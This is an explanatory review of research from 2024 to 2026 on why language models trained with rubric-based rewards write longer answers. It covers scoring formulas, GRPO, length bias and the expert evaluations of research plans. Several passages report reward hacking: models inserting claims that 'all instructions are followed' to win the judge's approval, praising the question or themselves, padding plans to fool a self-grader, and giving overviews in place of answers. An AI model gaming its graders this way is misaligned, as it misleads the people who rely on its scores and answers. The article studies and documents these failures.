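# Longer answers from language models trained on rubric rewards: what training reports found, 2024–2026

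## How rubric rewards work and why answer length matters

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing a result with the known solution or by running tests on the code. Tasks such as replying to a worried patient or planning an experiment cannot be checked this way, so many developers now use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A second language model decides which criteria the answer meets. A rubric made up of plain yes/no questions is often called a checklist. Training in which the rubric supplies the main reward is called Rubric-RL.

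Models trained on rubric rewards tend to write longer answers as their rubric scores rise. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting answers as more complete, but also wordier and with more unnecessary or false content. The added length may not always be a fault. A character count doesn't show whether a medical answer grew because it now includes a warning it lacked or because it now includes every possible warning.

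### From prompt to update

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a common workflow for methods that use a different rubric for each prompt. The settings that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, chose for medicine and science show what it looks like in practice:

1. The developers collect prompts, here about 20,000 in each field.
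2. Before training starts, a strong language model writes a rubric for each prompt, with a reference answer in view. These rubrics had 7 to 20 items. Each item carried a label, and each label stood for a weight: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9).
3. The model in training sees only the prompt and writes several answers to it, here 16.
4. A training judge, here the model GPT-4o-mini, reads each answer alongside the rubric and returns a yes or no for every criterion.
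5. A formula turns the verdicts into one number per answer, the rubric reward.
6. An update algorithm compares the 16 rewards and shifts the model toward the answers that scored best.

The usual formula in step 5 is a normalized weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. With positive weights, $R$ runs from 0 to 1 and equals the answer's coverage, the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns. This method is called additive aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues call it explicit, and they also tried an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single grade from 1 to 10.

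Some rubrics give negative weights to criteria for things an answer should avoid, and there are at least three conventions for scoring them. Gunjal and colleagues phrase such criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation") so that the formula above still works. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the negative weights, credit the answer with $|w_j|$ for each fault it avoids, and divide by the sum of all absolute weights. A third convention subtracts the penalty from the numerator and divides by the positive weights only. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses this convention, as does the standard reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also clips the result to between 0 and 1.

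Suppose an answer earns 4 of the 8 positive points on a rubric that also has one 2-point penalty. If the answer avoids the penalized fault, it scores (4 + 2)/10 = 0.60 under the second convention and 4/8 = 0.50 under the third. If it commits the fault, it scores 0.40 or 0.25. The gap can be large on real data. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored their untrained model's HealthBench answers both ways, they got 0.474 and 0.212 for the same answers. Rubric scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

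For step 6 most of the work in this area uses GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. GRPO gives each of the $G$ answers to a prompt an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $G$ rewards. The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some runs add a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all the answers get the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

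Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in scores the same effect as a large one. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for 0.40 and 0.60. An extra paragraph that meets one more minor criterion can therefore determine which answers the model is trained to imitate.

### How a longer answer can win without being better

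Suppose a parent writes that a toddler may have swallowed a button battery, and the response is graded on ten equally weighted criteria. One is advice to go to an emergency department at once. The other nine cover matters such as symptoms, X-ray findings, battery storage and a later visit to the pediatrician. A four-sentence answer that includes the emergency advice and meets three of the other criteria scores 0.40. A two-page answer scores 0.60 by meeting six of the other criteria, even though it recommends watching the child at home. If GRPO compared just these two, it would push the model toward the two-page answer.

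Unequal weights let the short answer win only if the difference in weight is large. With weight $w$ on the hospital criterion and 1 on each of the others, it needs $w + 3 > 6$, so the hospital criterion has to count for more than three of the others combined. On the scale that Gunjal and colleagues used, the long answer still wins, 0.58 to 0.42, if the hospital criterion is Essential and the other nine are Important. If the other nine are Optional, the short answer narrowly wins, 0.51 to 0.49.

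*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this trade compensation: meeting easy criteria makes up for missing the hard one, and a model in training meets the easy ones first because they take so little effort. The formula has no term for length, but length raises the reward indirectly, since each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and loses no points unless some criterion forbids it. Ryu and colleagues describe this using two standard measures for search engines, recall and precision. Coverage is a form of recall (how much of the wanted material turned up), and the reward has no matching measure of precision (how much of what turned up was wanted and true).

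Rubric criteria can be presence-based, which an answer meets by including something, or absence-based, which it meets by avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues give "Lists at least three symptoms of X" as an example of the first type and "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" as an example of the second. (The distinction is separate from the sign of the weight, so the second example can carry a positive weight.) Extra text rarely loses presence-based credit and may gain some, because it seldom undoes a fact that the answer already contains. However, each added sentence could fail an absence-based criterion. Although a rubric could in principle forbid many things, about nine-tenths of the weight in the main rubric collection that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed was on presence-based criteria.

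The training judge probably adds to the reward for longer answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that rubric judges err mostly by marking criteria as met when they were not. Under a lenient judge, a paragraph that only mentions a topic may earn the credit meant for a precise statement about it.

### History: length bias before rubrics

Answers grew longer under reward training even before rubrics were used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of the early 2020s, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran this procedure on three datasets. On one of them, a set of questions for web research, the average answer grew from 100 to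 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin, where length could not explain the rise. These within-bin gains made up 2% of the total on the web questions, 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. On the web questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. The paper acknowledges that these raters may well have favored longer answers themselves. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, also found reward models that scored longer answers higher, whether or not the extra length added helpful information.

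In 2024 evaluators began to correct for answer length. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, had a language model choose between a candidate's answer and a baseline's on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones. The paper adjusted for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the judge would have chosen had the answers been equally long. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead put a word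 limit in the prompt and counted any answer that exceeded it as a loss. It argued that most requests have no single right length, since that depends on where and why someone is asking.

Rubrics were introduced into training partly to address this problem. Gunjal and colleagues motivated them by pointing out that preference-based reward models tend to overfit to surface features, including response length. It was reasonable to hope rubrics would help, since a criterion about a drug's side effects doesn't favor long answers in general. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, still places verbosity in the most common class of reward hacking, which is raising a score without achieving what the score stands for.

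### Telling substance from padding

Some of the extra text in a long answer may be correct and wanted, like the signs that mean the toddler's parents should call an ambulance rather than drive. Some may be correct but unrequested, like advice on storing batteries, and some may be false. Padding is added text that is repetitive, generic or not asked for, even if a rubric criterion rewards it. Even accurate padding can do harm, because it can push the instruction to go to hospital onto the second page. Answer dilution is this effect of making needed content harder to find, even though it is still in the answer.

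It is easier to grade whether a statement is correct than whether an answer needs it. Ryu and colleagues split answers into units of about a sentence and had a language model label each unit for factual correctness and for necessity. They checked the grader they chose for training against the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 answers. Its labels correlated with that verdict at 0.70 on correctness but only 0.53 on necessity. Any measurement of padding is similarly imprecise because it depends on judging necessity.

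One of four kinds of test that recur in the literature is the **length-matched comparison**, which makes the answers, or the limits on them, similar in length. If one model still wins, length cannot explain the win. The test does not show what the extra text contained, and a hard cap may remove wanted content along with the padding. The two models' answers must also overlap in length. Singhal and colleagues found so little overlap on two of their datasets that they trained an additional, more tightly restrained model to have something to compare. Statistical correction can be gamed, because a developer could deliberately cut short the answers a model does badly on so that the regression attributes the poor results to shortness. Dubois and colleagues had to add a safeguard against this.

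In **rubric-free judging**, a model or person judges whole answers without seeing the rubric. This is the most direct check on whether a rubric gain is a gain in quality, because the judge can notice padding, dilution and a missed decision together. The results also depend heavily on the judge's instructions, so a single win rate is only about as trustworthy as the prompt used to get it. The judge prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues asks for scores on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then an overall score, and it warns that a long list with several errors should rank below a short accurate answer. One model that Ryu and colleagues trained had a win rate against the untrained model of 20.7% under that prompt and 88.6% under a different one.

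A **claim audit** extracts each checkable statement from an answer and marks it true or false. It is the test for false content, provided the checker knows the subject. Error rates need careful reading, because an answer with 20 claims and 2 errors has the same rate as one with 60 claims and 6 errors, but the second contains three times as many errors. An audit doesn't detect padding or omissions. A two-page answer on batteries would pass if every statement in it were true, even if it never mentioned the hospital.

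Human raters can say whether an answer was useful to them, and experts can say whether it got the decision right, but people also like long answers. AlpacaEval at first didn't correct for length because, according to Dubois and colleagues, human raters showed similar biases. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which raters may miss when the task is hard. If someone prefers the longer of two medical answers, that preference alone doesn't show whether they are responding to substance or to an appearance of thoroughness.

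## First checklist and rubric training reports, 2024–2025

The researchers who first trained language models on rules, checklists and rubrics rarely published how long the answers became, so the evidence on length from 2024 and 2025 is mostly indirect. Several teams noticed padded answers during training and added criteria to stop them, one team published length-controlled scores, and some papers print answers from differently trained models side by side.

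### Forerunners that scored by rule or checklist

In 2024 researchers used checklists mainly for evaluation. *CheckEval* (2024) split a judge's overall verdict into yes/no questions, which raised the average agreement between judge models by 0.45. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues published the same year, a language model writes the checklist from the user's instruction. Neither group trained a model on the scores, so neither could measure how such training affects answer length.

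OpenAI did train on yes/no judgments. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chat model to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without also refusing harmless ones. They wrote about twenty propositions about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the training added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

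$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's estimates or a combination of several, and Mu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_i$ so that ideal answers would rank above flawed ones. They updated the model with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

These rules favored short answers, at least for refusals. The ideal refusal of a dangerous request was a brief apology and a statement that the model could not help. One proposition checked whether a response contained anything more, and it had to be false for an ideal refusal. The paper gives no response lengths. Its closest measurement is the share of refusals in the ideal style. For medium-sized models, that share was 0% after training for helpfulness alone and 76.7% with the rule-based reward. The ideal style also excluded lecturing and references to policy, so the figure doesn't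 measure brevity alone. The printed examples show a difference in length. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the model trained only for helpfulness refused in three sentences, and the model trained on the rules refused in one.

A rule against extra text also requires a grader that can recognize extra text. On a hand-labeled test set, the largest grader judged the proposition about additional content correctly 89% of the time. The two middle-sized graders judged it correctly 10% and 8% of the time, although their accuracy across all propositions was about 75% and 68%. Mu and colleagues used the largest grader in their main experiments.

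### From checklists to preference pairs

Refusals are a narrow case, because the developers know in advance what a good refusal looks like. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied checklists to general instruction following, where a user may ask for a certain format, tone and content at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

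They compared two ways of writing the checklists. The direct method, which follows Cook and colleagues, prompts a model to turn the instruction into yes/no questions. In the candidate-based method, four small models of different sizes first answer the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads their answers, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the candidate-based checklist was better on 56% and the direct one on 38%. Models trained on candidate-based checklists also did better on most tests, so the main results use that method.

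A checklist based on possible failures can include wordiness as one of them. One user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Two of the five items on the checklist for that question are that the text is free of irrelevant information and that it is concise, and together they carry 150 of the 420 points. This is a single printed example, but it shows that a checklist can reward leaving material out as well as including it.

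Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores an answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the procedure averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. Language models are poor at checks such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For items like that, the model also writes a short program that returns 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of the program's result and the model's averaged score. The answer's total is the weighted average of its item scores, so this is additive aggregation with graded scores instead of yes/no verdicts.

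The starting model then wrote two answers to each instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, labeled the higher-scoring answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities, and does not calculate a reward for new answers.

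Under GRPO, the model keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them, so if the model starts adding a kind of padding that the judge scores highly, training reinforces it immediately. This experiment used DPO, and the judge scored only answers from the starting model. DPO could still teach the model to write more if the longer answer in a pair usually won, but it could not reward a new kind of padding that emerged during training. A small change in length here would therefore be weak evidence about how GRPO affects length.

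Even so, models trained in the early runs sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. They then added one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must address the request directly "without excessive or off-topic information" and in a style that suits the context. Since the requirement is only one item in a weighted average, an answer can fail it and still outscore one that meets it. It would account for 100 of the 520 points on the dyspraxia checklist. The main text doesn't compare training with and without the requirement, so its effect is unknown.

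The main text also omits response lengths, but it gives scores on two benchmarks that adjust for length. AlpacaEval uses the regression by Dubois and colleagues. Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, has a style-controlled score that adjusts for length and formatting. The numbers below are win rates in percent. Skywork is an existing reward model, and the "judge alone" model learned from the same 72B judge without a checklist.

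| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 36.2 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Trained on checklists | 36.2 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Trained on judge alone | 28.8 | 33.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Trained on Skywork | 44.8 | 41.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |

On AlpacaEval, checklist training gained 2.7 points before the length correction and 0.9 after it, which would fit somewhat longer answers. The remaining 0.9 points correspond to about seven of the benchmark's 805 instructions and could easily be noise. On Arena-Hard, however, the gain grew from 3.3 points to 5.6 after the adjustment for length and formatting. If either had produced the raw gain, the adjustment should have shrunk it. The two results conflict, and the conflict can't be resolved without the answer lengths. The AlpacaEval correction took 6.0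 points off the gain from the Skywork reward model and 1.8 off the gain from checklists, which suggests that the reward model lengthened answers more.

The gains by type of constraint give some idea of what any extra text contained. FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction that has one to five of them. Checklist training raised the average from 71.4% to 75.3%. The largest gain was on content constraints (60.0% to 66.4%), followed by format (60.0% to 64.0%), style (87.3% to 90.7%) and situation (78.1% to 80.0%).

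A content constraint narrows an open question. For example, a user who asks how economic data might affect interest rates may add that the answer should also consider inflation. Meeting such a constraint usually takes more text, so if checklist training did lengthen the answers, some of the growth was probably substance the user asked for. However, the content score fell slightly below the untrained model's when Viswanathan and colleagues left out either the programs (55.2%) or the judge (59.2%).

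### Text written for the judge

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more blatant form of padding during reinforcement learning in which a judge scored new answers throughout. AdvancedIF is a benchmark from Meta with 1,645 conversations and rubrics written by human experts. It covers single requests with six or more instructions, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions that a developer sets in advance. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on separate prompts, using rubrics that a model generated.

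Their reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so no number of easy criteria could make up for a missed one. Misleading the judge could still earn the reward. In early experiments, the model began to insert statements such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers, and the judge rewarded them.

He and colleagues made two changes. They trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with human labels from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric:

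- whether the response is clean, without odd artifacts "such as very verbose self-evaluation"
- whether the response is complete, so that its last sentence isn't cut off

The completeness criterion suggests that some answers had grown until they hit the output limit. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either criterion gets nothing, so both are much stricter than the universal requirement of Viswanathan and colleagues, where an answer that fails loses only part of its score.

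The paper illustrates the effect with a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. When training included the two criteria, the model wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it followed each joke with a note on which instructions the joke satisfied, added a paragraph saying that all the requirements were met, revised one joke, and then repeated the whole set more than once. This second response is over five times as long, and nearly all of the extra text is padding.

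Something similar happened when He and colleagues trained against the original judge instead of the improved one. When a user asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points, the model wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation points and rewrote the entire text several times to correct the number. The answer's length therefore depended on the judge's quality as well as the rubric.

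He et al. write that the added criteria "fully address" the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. They give no response lengths, no count of how often the artifacts appeared, and no benchmark scores for a model trained without the criteria. The gain on AdvancedIF, from 51.4% to 58.1% of answers meeting every criterion, reflects the whole method, not just the added criteria.

The paper also tested a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met, which is additive aggregation with equal weights. The overall score with this reward was 53.6%, only slightly better than with no training. On single requests with many instructions, the score fell to 49.8%, well below the untrained model's 60.7%. On instructions carried over from earlier turns, the fractional reward scored 64.4%, compared with 56.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. The paper reports an overall score of 55.7% for a mixture of the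 two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8%. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. It is unknown whether the fractional reward produced longer answers.

In a later experiment on part of the same benchmark, answers became shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) used the 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, kept 81 of them for validation, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a continuous reward calculated from the criteria. On the validation prompts, the mean length fell by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30.

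The score gain may be somewhat overstated, because the same 81 prompts were used to choose which version of the model to keep. That choice was based on score rather than length, so the fall in length is less likely to be biased by it. Answers probably got shorter because the prompts combine instructions about format, length and things to leave out, so an unnecessary paragraph can break a criterion as easily as meet one. If so, the growth in other settings comes from the content of the rubrics and isn't an inevitable result of adding up criteria.

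Self-praise also appeared in creative tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B mainly for writing and emotional conversation, using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples. Early in training, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its rewards spiked though its answers did not really improve. Huang and colleagues collected the answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted them by pattern and wrote a "defense rubric" for the later stages.

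The defense rubric gives a score of zero to any answer that opens with praise of the user's question, such as "This is a great question", or contains praise of the answer itself, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues report that this rubric made training more stable and allowed longer runs. They also describe a saturation rule, under which further improvement on one criterion earns less and less once the score passes a threshold. In principle this should weaken the incentive to keep adding material on the same point, but they don't test the rule separately.

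The filter can easily catch both kinds of praise because they use stock phrases, but it would miss an accurate paragraph that nobody needed. The main text gives no response lengths, and its claim of "high token efficiency" refers to the small amount of training data. The paper compares two answers to the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied in one paragraph that it had no personal experiences and asked about the user's. The trained model's answer was about three times as long, a four-paragraph story about a solo trek in the Alps. The style rubric called for short, plain sentences and restraint, but it did not keep this answer short or plain, and the story describes the narrator's body as "a symphony of ache". The example was hand-picked, so it can't show how long the trained model's answers are on average.

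Huang and colleagues also found that improving a model on one kind of task could make it worse at another. When they trained only on creativity and empathy, scores fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, two benchmarks that check whether a text meets exact constraints. Training only on instruction following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction following. The final model improved by an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, though it still lost 1.9 points on IFEval.

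### First results in medicine and science

In medicine, the main test was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message the model must answer. Physicians wrote about 48,000 grading criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The benchmark reports an overall score and separate scores for accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. HealthBench-Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations on which models did especially badly.

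HealthBench scores answers with a weighted rubric, so any advantage long answers have in rubric training may carry over to the test. A large gain on HealthBench shows that the model's answers met more of the physicians' criteria, but not how much other text they contained.

Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubric rewards with a simpler baseline, in which the judge grades an answer from 1 to 10 (a Likert scale) without a rubric. They used both approaches to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench in relative terms. In a separate experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The Likert-trained model scored 23.9%, a version whose judge also saw a reference answer scored 31.7%, and the best rubric-trained model scored 35.9%. They later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

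The best method was the implicit one, in which a judge gives a single grade for the whole rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that the explicit method, a fixed weighted sum, was easier to interpret but could be brittle and hard to tune. An implicit judge can mark down a bloated answer that covers every item, but its instructions are to grade by how well the answer satisfies the rubric, and they don't mention length. The paper reports no response lengths for either method, so it is unclear whether implicit grading made any difference to length.

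The rubrics did little to reward brevity. The prompt that generated them suggested a criterion on conciseness only "if brevity is valued", and then only as an Optional item. The explicit method gives Optional items a weight of 0.3 and Important items a weight of 0.7, so a wordy sentence that meets one Important criterion adds more to the reward than failing the conciseness criterion takes away.

Even the Pitfall items often rewarded longer answers. The rubric writer was instructed in its prompt to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One printed rubric, for a patient with too much acid in the blood, penalizes an answer that fails to mention the risk of correcting the problem too quickly, so avoiding the penalty means adding a sentence. This may help explain why removing all the Pitfall items left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues instead explain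 the result by saying that language models are bad at anticipating another model's mistakes.

Another of their baselines used the same four general criteria for every prompt, with equal weights. One criterion was conciseness, so it made up a quarter of the reward. The model trained this way did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires, which is plausible. The model may also have learned to be brief, which would put it at a disadvantage on a test that rewards coverage. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

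The science results are better evidence that something other than length improved. Gunjal and colleagues tested the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where the best rubric method beat the Likert baseline by a relative 7%. Multiple-choice answers are scored only as right or wrong, so padding doesn't raise the score. The trained model may still have written longer reasoning before choosing, but that reasoning is useful if it leads to more correct choices. The result isn't direct evidence about the HealthBench gain, which came from a separate model trained on medical prompts.

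On HealthBench, the paper doesn't compare answers of similar length or compare whole answers without a rubric. The Likert baseline would control for length if its answers had grown just as much, but the paper doesn't give the lengths. Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and scored the final answers in the main comparison. If it was lenient, the model could learn to exploit this in training and benefit from it again in the test. Researchers at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues did this work, measured answer lengths on HealthBench in a later study.

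*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports a larger gain on the harder subset, HealthBench-Hard, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 7.0 to 27.5 after training on 2,000 examples. This was the best result at the time for an open model of similar size. The training method generates rubrics for individual medical conversations, starting from a limited number of human-made examples, and uses them as rewards. The paper draws three design rules from its experiments, none of which concerns length: writing rubrics for the specific case, using judges whose verdicts remain reliable across model families, and keeping training prompts on which the rewards still vary.

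On a HealthBench rubric with 40 positive points, a rise in score from 7.0 to 27.5 means going from about 3 net points to 11. A model could gain those eight points by identifying what the patient most needs to hear, by avoiding penalized errors, or by adding a long list of considerations that happens to include enough of what the physicians wanted. The score would be the same in each case, so the size of the increase doesn't rule out length as a source of the gain.

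## Research plans and reports, and what expert readers preferred

Someone who asks for a research plan or a literature survey usually wants breadth. A good plan includes the control experiments a reviewer would ask for, and a good survey doesn't leave out half the field. Extra length is therefore harder to dismiss as padding here than in a reply to a worried parent. People who know the subject can best judge whether it helps, and one research team asked such people to compare plans a model wrote before and after rubric training.

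### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. The user supplies a goal and its constraints, and the model proposes a method and experiments without running them. Carrying out each plan to see whether it works would be far too slow for training, so Goel and colleagues extracted rubrics from existing papers:

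1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three ideas in it that seem new.
2. For each idea, it writes the research goal that the paper's authors faced, 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet, and a reference solution.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts the 15 criteria to 10 and picks the best of the three sets, so each paper yields one training example.

The machine-learning set had 6,872 goals from conference papers. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative fields.

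The training judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. Unlike the model writing the plan, it could see the rubric and the reference solution, and checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing one. For each criterion, the judge listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, and the criterion counted as met only if there were no violations. The guidelines cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and needless cost or complexity. In principle, this scheme can penalize padding, because a plan that handles a criterion in an overcomplicated way gets no credit for it.

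Even so, plans grew much longer in early experiments. Goel and colleagues blame the extra chances to meet criteria and model judges' bias toward long text. They responded with a limit of 750 words, enforced through the reward:

$$R = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} - P$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the plan exceeds the limit or lacks the required tags, and 0 otherwise. An overlong plan that meets all ten criteria scores 0, the same as a short plan that meets none, so exceeding the limit can never raise the score. The limit applies only to the plan, and the model may reason for longer before writing it.

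### The expert comparison

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and the team allotted 45 minutes per judgment, or 225 hours in total. The experts compared the plans on five criteria and scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student. The team showed them the rubric only after they had given these ratings, and told them not to change the ratings afterward. After catching an annotator using a language model during a pilot, the team also hid instructions in white text to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

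| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89, on a scale where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. These unanimous verdicts add little to the overall 70% figure, because three raters choosing independently, each with a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, would produce about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses in 100 goals.

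The comparison matched length by applying the same limit to both models, and the untrained model kept to the required format more than 99% of the time. The plans may still have differed in length below the limit, and the main text gives no averages. One plan by the untrained model, printed in the appendix, is roughly 600 words long. If that is typical, training could have lengthened the plans by a quarter at most. Without a limit, they could have grown far more, but a quarter more text could still sway some readers.

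The low feasibility score is the clearest sign of padding. The experts' instructions defined a feasible plan as one with fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity, and the trained model did much worse on that question. A model can stay within the 750-word limit and still add experiments by describing each one briefly. That would also explain why the experts found the plans somewhat less clear to execute.

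An ablation with the smaller Qwen3-4B suggests that the paper-specific criteria were partly responsible. Goel and colleagues had three language models compare plans from the full method with plans from a version trained on the general guidelines alone. The full method's plans won 63.4% of comparisons overall and 85.3% on soundness, but only 16.2% on feasibility. Ten specific criteria apparently made a plan more thorough but also harder to carry out.

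Overall, experts thought the trained model's plans were worth having despite the unnecessary steps. Their preference doesn't show that the plans would lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. To judge soundness, experts were asked which plan proposes a "more thorough investigation", and that wording favors plans with more experiments. The study also probably understates the harm from answer dilution, because an expert with 45 minutes can find the important step in a crowded plan, while a student skimming it might not.

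### Self-graded gains and stronger judges

During training, Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the plans with the same rubrics. The two sets of scores moved in the same direction at first, but after about step 120 the self-graded score kept rising while Claude's began to diverge from it. The self-graded scores for economy of cost and effort also rose, while Claude's fell.

Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the self-grader. The word limit was in place throughout. They used Claude's scores to decide when to stop and took the model from step 100, before the divergence. The expert preference therefore applies to that early version, and a model trained until its self-grader's scores stopped rising might have done worse.

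The team also had three stronger models score the plans against the rubrics and, separately, compare whole plans under instructions that followed the experts' guidelines. The first column of the table below gives the percentage of rubric criteria that Claude marked as met before and after training. The other columns show how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan without seeing a rubric.

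| Field | Claude, with rubric | Claude, whole plan | GPT-5, whole plan | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 23.2 → 30.2 | 51.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Preprints | 24.1 → 27.9 | 29.3% | 55.9% | 64.8% |
| Medicine | 38.8 → 43.5 | 28.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |

Claude found that the trained model's medical plans met more of the rubric's criteria, but when it compared the plans without the rubric, it chose the untrained model's about seven times in ten. A higher rubric score from a strong outside judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the same judge will prefer the plan overall.

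One reason to discount Claude's preferences is that it agreed with the expert majority on the machine-learning plans only 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Gemini. But no experts rated the medical or preprint plans, so nobody knows which judge was right about those.

### Evolving rubrics in DR Tulu

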